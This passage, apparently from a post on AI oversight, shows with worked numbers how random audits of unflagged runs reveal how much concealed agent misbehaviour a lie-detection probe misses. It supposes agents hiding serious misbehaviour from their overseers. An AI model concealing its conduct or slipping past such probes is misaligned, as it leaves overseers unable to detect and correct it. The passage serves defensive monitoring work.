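Random audits could supply the missing test, because they can reveal concealed misbehavior that nobody staged. Suppose a probe trained on contextual falsehoods flags 70% of the serious cases in the running example and 1% of innocent runs. Among the 1,000 runs with the visible feature, it flags 140 serious cases and eight innocent runs. If people check only those 148 runs, they will find 140 serious cases and no evidence that the probe missed any.

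If the builders also check a random 100 of the 852 runs that the probe didn't flag, they will find about seven more cases. Scaling that up to all 852 runs gives about 60 missed cases, which brings the total to 200 and lowers the probe's measured catch rate to its true value of 70%. These seven cases are also the builders' first labeled examples of serious misbehavior that the agent concealed and the probe missed.
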